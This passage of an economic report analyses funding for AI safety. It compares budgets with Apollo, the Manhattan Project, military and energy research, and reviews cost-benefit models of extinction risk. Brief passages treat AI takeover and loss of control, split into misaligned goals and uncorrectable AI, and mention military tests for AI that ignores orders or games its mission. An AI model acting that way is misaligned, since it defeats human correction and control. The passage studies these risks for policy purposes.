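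The mission is the closest of the three to AI safety in subject. Both need AI researchers, computing power and cooperation with the companies that build advanced models. However, nearly all of the mission's money counts as capabilities or general science spending. Work on whether scientists can trust a model's results would count as safety only in the broad sense. But if even half of the $5 billion is new money, agencies found it within eight months of a presidential order, far faster than Congress has acted on CAISI.

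### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Advocates of large research programmes often invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Some now propose an AI safety programme on the scale of Apollo. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service compared both with federal energy research in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*:

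| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Average per year (2008 dollars) | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $33 billion in today's money and Apollo almost $150 billion, converting from 2008 dollars on the basis that prices have risen by about half since then. At the time, they cost $2.2 billion and $19.4 billion. Another NASA figure for Apollo is $25.4 billion, probably because analysts differ on whether to include related space missions.

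Apollo's funding peaked in fiscal 1966 at $3.0 billion, two-thirds of NASA's budget. The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but the percentages it gives, 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP, fit fiscal 1945 much better. The federal government spent about $93 billion in 1945, and 1 percent of that, $0.9 billion, was about 0.4 percent of GDP. In 1946 federal spending fell to about $55 billion, and 1 percent of that was only about a quarter of a percent of GDP.

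The peak years look very different under different conversions to today's terms. CBO (2026) puts federal spending, excluding interest on the debt, at $6.37 trillion for fiscal 2026. SIPRI's figures imply a US GDP of about $31 trillion.

| Peak year expressed as | Manhattan Project ($ billion) | Apollo ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Money of the time | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Today's prices | About 13 | About 25 |
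| The same share of federal spending today, excluding interest | 64 | 140 |
| The same share of GDP today | About 120 | About 120 |

Adjusting for prices shows what the same labour and materials might cost today, while a share of GDP shows how much of its income the country was willing to give up. For the Manhattan Project, the figure based on GDP is about nine times the price-adjusted one, because the American economy has grown so much since 1945. Using the project's share of federal spending gives a lower figure than using its share of GDP, because the federal government spent about two-fifths of GDP in 1945 and spends less than a quarter now. Including interest payments, as the Congressional Research Service did, would add about $10 billion to the $64 billion figure and somewhat over $20 billion to the $140 billion figure.

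### Why the peaks did not last

Funding rose quickly and then fell quickly in all three cases that the Congressional Research Service studied. Apollo's funding peaked three years before the first landing. By then NASA had paid for much of the design work, the factories and the launch sites, and most of the remaining work was building and flying the rockets and spacecraft.

Large one-time costs explain much of this pattern. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know which bomb fuel they could produce in time, so they built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State. These two sites took more than four-fifths of the project's money, while Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, took about 4 percent. The Saturn V rockets and the two kinds of spacecraft accounted for almost two-thirds of Apollo's cost.

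AI safety research has no obvious equivalent of Oak Ridge. The closest is the large amount of computing power it could use, but chips become outdated within a few years. Its other main cost is skilled people. If funding tripled for four years and then collapsed, the field would train researchers and then lay them off just as more capable models arrived. A steady budget like NNSA's would suit this research better than a peak like Apollo's.

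In 1942 the army also underestimated the cost of the atomic bomb. It expected to spend about $148 million by 1944, but the project eventually cost fifteen times as much. Wartime secrecy made this overrun possible. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to provide whatever the project needed, while most members knew nothing about it. No one could fund a civilian AI programme that way today, and the public arguments over Golden Dome are a more realistic guide to how Congress would treat one.

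### A defined product and a single customer

Both historical programmes had goals that anyone could verify had been met. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and a test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 showed that it had. Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back. The government was also the only customer, so it didn't need to persuade private buyers to adopt a Moon rocket or worry about whether one could make a profit.

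Energy research had neither advantage. The government wanted energy that was secure, cheap and clean, and these aims often conflicted. Even when an invention worked, power companies and households still had to be persuaded to adopt it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts think regulation or financial incentives do more to spread energy technology than new research. It concludes that the two programmes may be useful analogies for funding but are a limited guide to energy policy.

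AI safety looks more like energy on both counts. A safe AI system is not a finished product, because developers keep releasing more capable models and a method that works on one may fail on the next. Researchers also disagree about what would count as proof of success. The main users of any new safety method would be private companies, which might reject it if it made their models slower or less helpful.

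Some parts of the field could still follow Apollo's example. If Safeguarded AI's method works, for instance, a government could order an AI controller for its electricity grid with a guarantee against blackouts, then hold a public test of whether the controller meets that guarantee. The government would be both the sponsor and the customer. The safety of general-purpose chatbots and agents would still be unsolved, because nobody can write down everything such a system must not do.

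### Military spending on AI and its safety

The Pentagon publishes no complete total for what it spends on AI. It requested about $1.8 billion labelled as AI for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles, including their airframes, engines and weapons. The second figure is about seven times the first mostly because the Pentagon changed what it counted.

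Contracts are no better as a measure. The federal AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted average about $2.8 billion in obligations a year across all agencies, but a contract can mention AI when it is mainly for something else, and many that involve AI never use the term. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Those amounts are ceilings, so they are a poor guide to what the companies received.

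The Army has had the clearest budget lines for AI research. For fiscal 2026 it received $17.0 million for basic research on AI and machine learning, $13.7 million for applied research and $37.5 million for more advanced technology, or about $68 million in all. The 2027 request contains no money for any of the three, according to the Department of War. The Army is almost certainly still working on AI, but it has probably moved the work into programmes for drones, electronic warfare and other weapons, where outsiders can no longer identify the AI spending separately.

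Spending on AI safety is even harder to find, because the published research tables have no line for it and the cost of testing an AI targeting system would normally be included in the cost of the weapon that uses it. Military testers mostly want to know whether a system works in bad weather, under attack or against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Such testing is safety work in the broad sense. It would partly overlap with safety work in the narrow sense if it also looked for AI systems that ignore orders or find unintended ways to complete a mission.

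The nearest identifiable budget is that of the office for Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of major weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. The office covers every kind of weapon, so AI is only part of its work. It has $336 million for fiscal 2026, and the White House requested $112 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. Funding for overseeing live-fire tests, which show how weapons and vehicles hold up against real munitions, would fall from $108 million to $11 million.

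The military may well do as much testing as before, because the armed services pay for most of it from other accounts and the management budget that includes test ranges would grow by 14 percent. But the services that want the weapons would do more of the evaluation themselves, at a time when the Pentagon is trying to buy many more autonomous weapons.

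## How large is the gap when like is compared with like?

Campaigners for AI safety sometimes compare government spending on it with military spending. In a proposed open letter called the Statement on AI Inconsistency, Knight Lee asks why the United States spends $800 billion a year on its military but less than $100 million on AI alignment and safety, a ratio of more than 8,000 to one. With 2026 figures, the American ratio ranges from 5 to 100,000, depending on which budgets one compares. If only research spending is counted, the ratio is between about 200 and 1,000 for the United States and much lower for Britain.

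### The Statement on AI Inconsistency

Lee posted the statement on the forum LessWrong, under the title *A better statement on AI risk*, and looked for an organisation to publish it. Many experts had already signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lee thought governments could accept that sentence, fund a small institute and feel they had done enough, whereas a demand about budgets would be harder to satisfy with little money.

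Lee's first premise is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, threatens the United States and NATO as much as all military threats combined. An earlier version of *A better statement on AI risk* called such AI "as likely to invade the US" as all other countries combined. The new wording is harder to check but easier to defend, because AI could kill many people without anything like an invasion.

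The second premise supports the first with forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Lee gives medians of 2.1 percent for superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 5 to 12 percent for AI experts, and 5 percent for both other experts and the public. The 2.1 and 12 percent come from a forecasting tournament and cover the period to 2100, but the 5 percent for AI experts comes from a survey about a different outcome, extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Lee also gives 6.16 percent for other experts in the notes, not 5. These flaws matter little, because even 2.1 percent is far more than the argument needs.

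Lee then answers the objection that American forces also protect countries in much greater danger of invasion. Lee replies that AI threatens those countries too, and that protecting others can't be the real reason for the military budget because US foreign aid is only about $100 billion a year. This is the weakest step in the argument, because most of the cost of defending allies is in the military budget itself, which pays for the troops stationed in Germany, Japan and South Korea and for the ships and aircraft that would reinforce them.

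The last premise is that habit explains the gap. Lee says that fear of invasion has declined for decades and fear of AI has grown, while budgets have barely changed. Lee's statement includes no evidence for this, and invasion may seem unlikely partly because the United States spends so much to deter it.

### From budgets to beliefs

According to the statement, anyone who defends the 8,000-fold gap must be 99.999 percent sure that AI will cause no catastrophe. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee's later version of the statement, explains the calculation. It assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is no worse than an 8 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. Dividing 8 percent by 8,000 gives 0.001 percent. Anyone who defends the gap must also be 99.95 percent sure of never adopting the experts' 2 percent estimate, because a 0.05 percent chance of adopting it already amounts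 to a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that raising either budget by 10 percent would cut the corresponding risk by about the same proportion. The budgets should be proportional to the risks only if that is true. Commenters disputed it. One wrote that defenders of the gap need only believe military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to their goals than AI safety spending. Another said they knew what a larger military budget would buy but not how to "buy AI safety".

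Lee replied that not knowing what works is no reason to spend almost nothing. If there is an even chance that 10 percent more money would cut AI risk by 10 percent, the expected cut is at least 5 percent. Lee also argued that a country whose enemies had drone swarms that could destroy all its tanks and ships would keep paying for research on defences, even if every idea so far had failed. The critic answered that "Concrete plans translate into a budget", and Lee could offer only a tentative list, including better security at AI companies, research grants and a reserve fund for an emergency shutdown of AI.

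Even a large error in Lee's assumption would not justify the gap by itself. Suppose that 10 percent more money cuts military risk by 10 percent but AI risk by only 0.1 percent, an example Lee treats as extreme. If the two risks are equal, the AI budget should then be a hundredth of the military budget, or $8 billion, which is still 80 times the $0.1 billion in the statement.

A better justification for the gap is that military budgets also serve other purposes, such as influence abroad and jobs at home. One commenter pointed out that military spending rewards politicians' constituents, and Lee agreed.

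### Total against total

Lee's two figures cover different groups of funders. The $800 billion comes from one government, while the $0.1 billion is the low end of an estimate for all funders worldwide. In the notes, Lee puts the budget of the American AI safety institute at $10 million. Using that figure instead of the $0.1 billion would have made the ratio 80,000.

The institute, now called CAISI, still gets at most $10 million. The military budget has grown to about $1,009 billion, or about 100,000 times as much. Counting all of NIST's AI work as safety spending reduces the ratio to about 18,000. Lee's original method, updated to include all public and philanthropic safety money worldwide, gives a ratio of 500 to 700, because donors have greatly increased their commitments.

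In Britain the ratio is far lower. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026) puts the Ministry of Defence's day-to-day spending at £42 billion for 2026–27, or 700 times AISI's £60 million. The £42 billion excludes capital spending on ships, aircraft and buildings. The full defence budget is more than £60 billion, at least 1,000 times AISI's.

By the same method, public climate finance of $760 billion is about 6,300 times the $120 million that governments worldwide spend on AI safety in the narrow sense. Counting only the $140 billion that governments paid from their own budgets reduces the ratio to about 1,200.

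### Research against research

Comparing only research budgets excludes spending on soldiers, fuel and wind farms. The Pentagon's $210 billion research and testing budget is still 21,000 times CAISI's budget, but the portion for basic and applied research is about $10 billion, only about 1,000 times CAISI's. DARPA's budget is 480 times CAISI's, and federal work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons gets at least 200 times as much as CAISI.

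These ratios are probably too high, because they leave out other federal safety money, such as grants from NSF and DARPA. If total federal spending on AI safety were actually $100 million, all the ratios would fall by nine-tenths, and DARPA's budget would be 48 times that total.

Counting philanthropy narrows the gap more. Donors will probably commit $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion in 2026, about a third of DARPA's annual budget, and much of it will come from Americans. Researchers in the field therefore have far more money than the federal government provides.

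In Britain, the science ministry's research budget averages £14.6 billion a year, about 240 times AISI's. That budget covers everything from medicine to space, so single programmes are a better comparison. By that standard, AI safety funding is not unusually small, since even the Met Office gets only six times as much as AISI.

Public energy research gets $55 billion worldwide, about 460 times as much as AI safety narrowly defined and 120 times as much as AI safety broadly defined. The lower ratio is less informative because much of the broad total has little to do with making AI systems safe.

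### Share of GDP

Dividing two budgets from the same country by its GDP doesn't change the ratio between them. It helps only when comparing different countries or periods.

The Office for Budget Responsibility expects British public spending to be £1,449 billion in 2026–27, or 45.6 percent of national income, which implies a GDP of about £3.18 trillion. American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025. It has grown since, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A GDP figure 6 percent higher would lower CAISI's share only from 32 to 30 cents per $1 million of GDP.

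| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | About $31 trillion (2025) | About £3.18 trillion (2026–27) |
| Public spending, excluding interest | $6.37 trillion, federal only (fiscal 2026) | £1,325 billion, all levels of government (2026–27) |
| AI safety institute | $10 million | £60 million |
| Institute's budget per million of GDP | $0.32 | £19 |
| Institute's budget per million of public spending | $1.57 | £45 |

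Relative to GDP, Britain spends nearly 60 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI. As a share of public spending, Britain spends about 29 times as much, but that comparison is less fair because the American total leaves out spending by states and cities. To match Britain's share of GDP, Congress would have to give CAISI about $585 million a year, nearly six times the $100 million that Obernolte proposed and then withdrew.

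Rich countries spend about 0.05 percent of GDP on public energy research. That is 26 times AISI's share of British GDP and about 1,550 times CAISI's share of American GDP. At its peak, the Apollo programme took 0.4 percent of American GDP, more than 12,000 times CAISI's share.

AISI's share of British public spending is falling for now. Total spending was £1,365.6 billion in 2025–26, up 5.8 percent on the year before (Financial News, *Public spending rises 5.8% to £1,365.6bn as debt interest falls*, 2026). AISI's £66 million budget was £48 of every £1 million spent that year. Its £60 million budget for 2026–27 is £41 of every £1 million. The extra money HM Treasury announced in October should reverse this fall. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's share to about £69 per £1 million of this year's spending.

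### Safety money against the industry it is meant to make safe

A growing AI industry gives safety researchers more models to test and more uses to worry about, so its size is a natural benchmark. The $285.9 billion of American private investment in AI companies in 2025 is about 29,000 times CAISI's budget. That figure excludes what the largest technology firms spend on their own data centres. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. The two figures can't be added together, because AI companies use some of their investors' money to rent computers in those data centres.

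Britain has much less private AI investment. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index put it at $4.5 billion for 2024, which is only 56 times AISI's budget. This makes Britain look better than it should, because AISI mainly tests models that American companies build. World totals are fairer:

| AI safety money counted | Amount in 2026 | The four companies' capital spending is larger by |
|---|---|---|
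| Governments only, narrow sense | $0.12 billion | 5,400 times |
| Governments and philanthropists | $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion | 340 to 430 times |
| Governments, philanthropists and AI companies | $1.9 billion to $4.9 billion | 130 to 340 times |

Lee says that spending on AI capabilities is 1,000 times spending on alignment, but Lee's own ranges, $200 billion to $600 billion for capabilities and $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion for alignment, imply a ratio between 1,000 and 6,000. Lee uses these figures to answer the worry that publicity for AI safety would also attract money to AI development. If the letter raised both kinds of spending by $1 billion, alignment spending would grow at least sixfold, while capabilities spending would rise by at most half a percent. That argument is weaker now that donors are committing well over $1 billion in 2026, because an extra $1 billion would less than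 double the safety total.

The International Energy Agency estimated total energy investment at $3.3 trillion in 2025, which is 60 times public spending on energy research. Relative to investment in each field, governments spend about 90 times as much on energy research as on AI safety. But much energy research aims to make energy cheaper or more plentiful, so climate science is a closer match for AI safety. If the world spends about $3 billion a year on climate science, energy investment is about 1,100 times as large, and the gap shrinks from 90-fold to fivefold.

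Investment in clean energy can't serve as the safety figure here, because a wind farm that replaces a coal plant is part of the energy industry as well as a way to make it less harmful.

Public contracts allow a narrower comparison between what governments spend on AI safety and what they spend on using AI. Stanford HAI counts $810 million of American AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, and $454.4 million of British contracts. The American total is 81 times CAISI's budget, while the British total is less than six times AISI's. The British total may be too high because it includes some contracts at their maximum value.

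### How the ratio moves

| What the institute's budget is compared with | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 100,000 | 700 (day-to-day spending only) |
| Private AI investment | 29,000 (2025) | 56 (2024) |
| Average public energy research in rich countries, as a share of GDP | 1,550 | 26 |
| Broad research budgets | 1,000 (basic and applied military research) | 240 (science ministry) |
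| Public AI contracts, 2024 | 81 | 6 |
| A single civilian science programme | 5 (fire and disaster research) | 6 (Met Office) |

The American ratio varies by a factor of about 20,000 between rows and the British one by more than 100, so a campaigner and a sceptic could each accurately quote a row that suits their case.

### Objections to comparing budgets

The larger budget in a comparison may be too large. If the United States spends too much on its military, cutting military spending could make the two budgets consistent. Using several benchmarks reduces this problem, because military research, nuclear non-proliferation and energy research each receive hundreds of times as much as AI safety, and it is unlikely that all three budgets are too large by that much. One commenter on Lee's statement also wrote that "risk alone isn't a good way to decide budgets". Lee agreed but replied that governments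 buy some things, such as flood barriers, to reduce risk, and that this spending should be somewhat proportional to the danger.

Armies and power stations are expensive whatever the size of the danger they address. This is a good reason not to compare AI safety spending with total military or climate spending, but a much weaker reason not to compare research programmes, which mostly pay for scientists and equipment.

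Some risks can also be reduced by law at little public cost. The commenter who disliked the military comparison would have called for a halt to dangerous AI development instead of more money. Lee answered that people can support both. Regulation makes budgets a poor measure of how seriously a government takes AI. The European Union, for example, spends less than Britain on testing but has far stronger legal powers over AI companies. But governments also regulate car exhausts and nuclear plants, and they still pay for research in those fields. AI regulators need reliable tests to tell whether a company is complying.

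New fields usually look small beside old ones. AISI dates from 2023, while governments have had large energy research programmes since the 1970s. But governments can fund a new programme quickly when they want to, as the United States did with Golden Dome and the Genesis Mission.

Another objection is that budgets don't reveal beliefs. One of Lee's critics argued that nobody in a democracy has to think the military is 8,000 times more useful, because each year's budget depends heavily on the last one and on what politicians can agree to add. The difference between Britain and the United States supports this. By Lee's reasoning, their ratios would mean that British officials consider AI about a hundred times more dangerous, relative to war, than American officials do. A simpler explanation is that a British prime minister took an interest in AI safety in 2023 and could fund an institute without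 waiting for Congress.

### Which claims survive

Lee's conclusion that officials must be 99.999 percent sure of avoiding an AI catastrophe does not follow, because it treats a budget as a measure of what officials believe and ignores the military's other purposes. The 8,000-fold figure is also out of date, and it compares one government's military spending with global funding for AI safety.

There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that the US federal government spends hundreds of times more on comparable defence research than on CAISI. Even if hidden grants made the true safety total ten times larger, the gap would still be at least twentyfold. The United States also clearly spends far less than Britain relative to the size of its economy, since that comparison is between the annual public budgets of two similar institutes.

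The British government spends little on AI safety compared with defence, but not unusually little compared with other specialised public research. Worldwide, public spending on AI safety is tiny compared with investment in AI, but that ratio is a poor guide to how much governments should spend. If chip prices doubled, AI investment could rise sharply without making AI systems more dangerous or creating more work for safety researchers.

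## How much spending would a cost-benefit analysis justify?

A US budget of $1 billion a year for AI safety, a hundred times what CAISI gets, would pass a standard cost-benefit test if ten years of that spending lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Some economists have proposed far larger sums, up to several percent of GDP. Those proposals depend on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

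### The expected-loss calculation

A protective measure is worth funding if it costs less than the cut in the probability of disaster multiplied by the value of what the disaster would destroy. Economists usually value lives by taking the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death and scaling it up to one expected death avoided. They call the result the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure US agencies use.

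Suppose an AI disaster would kill everyone in a country of 330 million people, slightly fewer than in the United States. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $3.3 quadrillion, about a hundred times US GDP. A programme that cut the probability of this disaster by one in 1,000 would save 330,000 lives on average, worth $3.3 trillion. Cutting it by one in a million would save 330 lives on average, worth $3.3 billion.

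Even the smaller benefit is 330 times CAISI's $10 million budget. CAISI would break even if it lowered the probability by three in a billion.

Multiplying a reduction in risk by the value of a statistical life is more reliable for small risks than for large ones, because that value comes from people's choices about small risks. At $10 million per statistical life, reducing someone's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 to them, which almost anyone could pay. By the same arithmetic, reducing it by 10 percentage points would be worth $1 million to them, which few people have.

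Because so much is at stake, the formula can also justify almost any programme that someone claims has a tiny effect. The US military budget of about $1 trillion would pass the cost-benefit test if it cut the yearly chance of the country's destruction by three in 10,000. Passing the test therefore means little without evidence that the effect is real.

### What the last dollar achieves

A budget can pass this test and still be too large or too small. In the same imaginary country, suppose that each further billion dollars achieves less than the one before:

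| Spending | Cut in the probability of disaster | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 20 in a million | $66 billion |
| Second $1 billion | 2 in a million | $6.6 billion |
| Third $1 billion | 0.2 in a million | $0.66 billion |

A $3 billion budget would bring benefits of about $73 billion, so it would easily pass a cost-benefit test. But the third billion would bring only $660 million in benefits, less than it costs, so the best of these budgets is $2 billion.

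The justified budget is the same whether the total risk is 1 percent or 30 percent, as long as each billion spent reduces that risk by the same number of percentage points. A higher risk justifies a larger budget only if the same spending would then remove more of it. If no research could reduce the risk, the best research budget would be zero.

### The 37 percent rule from computer security

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates their result that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing on protection.

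If each dollar removes the same small fraction, k, of the remaining risk, and the expected loss with no spending is E, then spending z dollars reduces the expected loss to E × e^(−kz). The firm's total cost is z + E × e^(−kz), which is lowest when z = ln(kE)/k. If kE is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing. If k is very large, a small sum removes nearly all the risk. The best budget is largest between these extremes, at kE = e, where it equals E/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss with no spending.

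Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved the rule for a wider set of curves, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). The curves must be log-convex, which means no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

AI safety may not meet that condition. If a method for making AI reliably safe works only once it is complete, half the money buys nothing, and it could be right to spend 90 percent of the expected loss on completing it. The rule also assumes a single, risk-neutral decision-maker facing a monetary loss, as *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) sets out. An AI company would bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so the company's best budget would be too small for society. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid extinction.

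The rule suits ordinary business losses better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies it to controls on what AI agents may do, which is close to its original purpose. For a 1 percent risk that everyone in the example country would die, the limit would be about $12 trillion, far too high to help set a budget. The rule is still a useful check on other models.

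### Jones's share of GDP

Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

Jones accepts that the analogy is loose, and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent is also roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, but a cost-benefit test needs the number of deaths the precautions prevented.

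Jones then models a single risk of extinction that arrives after a set period, normally ten years. Spending lowers the risk along this curve:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is the amount spent and α is how well the spending works. In the baseline case, δ is 1 percent, half of that is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. Jones assumed these values and did not estimate them from data. In the baseline, a life is worth $10 million and future generations are given no weight.

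The March 2025 version of the model gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending each year (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

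Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, because even the first dollar spent would have brought less than a dollar of benefit. The model also gives zero if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent and everything else stays at the baseline, or if either the avoidable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value.

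These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. The risk would fall from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The Gordon-Loeb rule also applies, since Jones's curve has the same exponential form, and would limit total spending to about $18,000 per person.

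The discrepancy seems to arise because the equations include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of costs included, the same equations give a best budget of zero in the baseline case. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

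Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP, about $310 billion a year in the United States, is justified in most cases. After this correction, that conclusion holds only if the risk is higher than the baseline, the spending is more effective, or the analysis gives some weight to future generations.

The corrected model is also a poor guide to small budgets. Under its baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion would lower the risk by about one in nine million and return roughly 40 cents on the dollar. But these estimates come from an assumption about what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve. The first billion could go to the most promising projects and do far better.

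### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the US government's standard cost-benefit methods to argue for more spending to reduce catastrophic risks in general. They avoid relying on longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future deserves great weight. If it would be overwhelmingly bad for future generations never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny cuts in the risk of extinction. Voters would not accept that, so Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of present citizens are enough to justify more spending.

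"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these imply at least a 17 percent risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same every decade, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

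They then consider a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, which they assume would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
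| Share that benefits Americans already alive | $517 billion |

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation puts all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If the calculation also used a standard value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

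However, at most $10 billion of the package is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics, so the whole package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing. To justify its own cost, the $10 billion would still have to reduce the risk, but only by about one in 65,000, or one in 52,000 if the analysis counts only Americans already alive.

The 0.1-point cut in risk is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 of them. The margin between benefit and cost shrinks if lives are valued at less. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite,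 it would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test.

Safety measures also protect people in other countries, which gives each government a reason to wait for others to pay. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would cost the United States more than the country would gain, but a group of countries could share the cost and all benefit.

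### How much risk is worth taking?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for much faster growth, and how much it should pay to remove that risk. The nickname "p(doom)" refers to the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its power.

They divide that probability into four parts. AI that can do every economically valuable task has to arrive (p1) and take over the main decisions (p2). Then either its goals conflict with human interests from the start (p3), or they start out compatible but nobody can correct them when they go wrong (p4). The total is p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4. If each part is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent.

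An imaginary planner who acts for everyone then compares two futures. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, it might grow by 30 percent a year, but everyone might die at once. The choice depends mainly on θ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a 3 percent discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is:

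| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how much better wealth can make life, so even enormous growth can't compensate for much risk of losing a life that is already good. The discount rate matters far less than θ. At θ = 1.5, discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent give acceptable risks between 0.08 and 0.28 percent.

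Under the same realistic assumptions, the planner would accept certain extinction in return for rapid growth only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never accept that trade.

Growiec and Prettner use θ = 1 to estimate willingness to pay, which gives lower figures. Society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption that grows by 30 percent a year would return to its original level in about seven years.

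They also say that society should pay at least 10 percent of consumption even if the AI scientist Yann LeCun is right that p(doom) is below 0.01 percent. But the 10 percent is what they say society should pay to remove a risk of about 2 percent once AI has already taken over. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5 percent.

These figures measure the most that society would pay to remove the whole risk, which no research programme can guarantee, so they are not budgets. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment "colossal", but their model does not link research spending to the probability of disaster.

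### Paying with computing power

An AI company can also support safety by giving up computing power that it would otherwise use for research or customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If it moves at full speed, there is a 75 percent probability that people lose control of AI during that period.

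Part of the danger grows with each month that a capable system exists, and part with each gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger by multiplying it by e^(−S). Knowledge gained earlier therefore protects people for longer.

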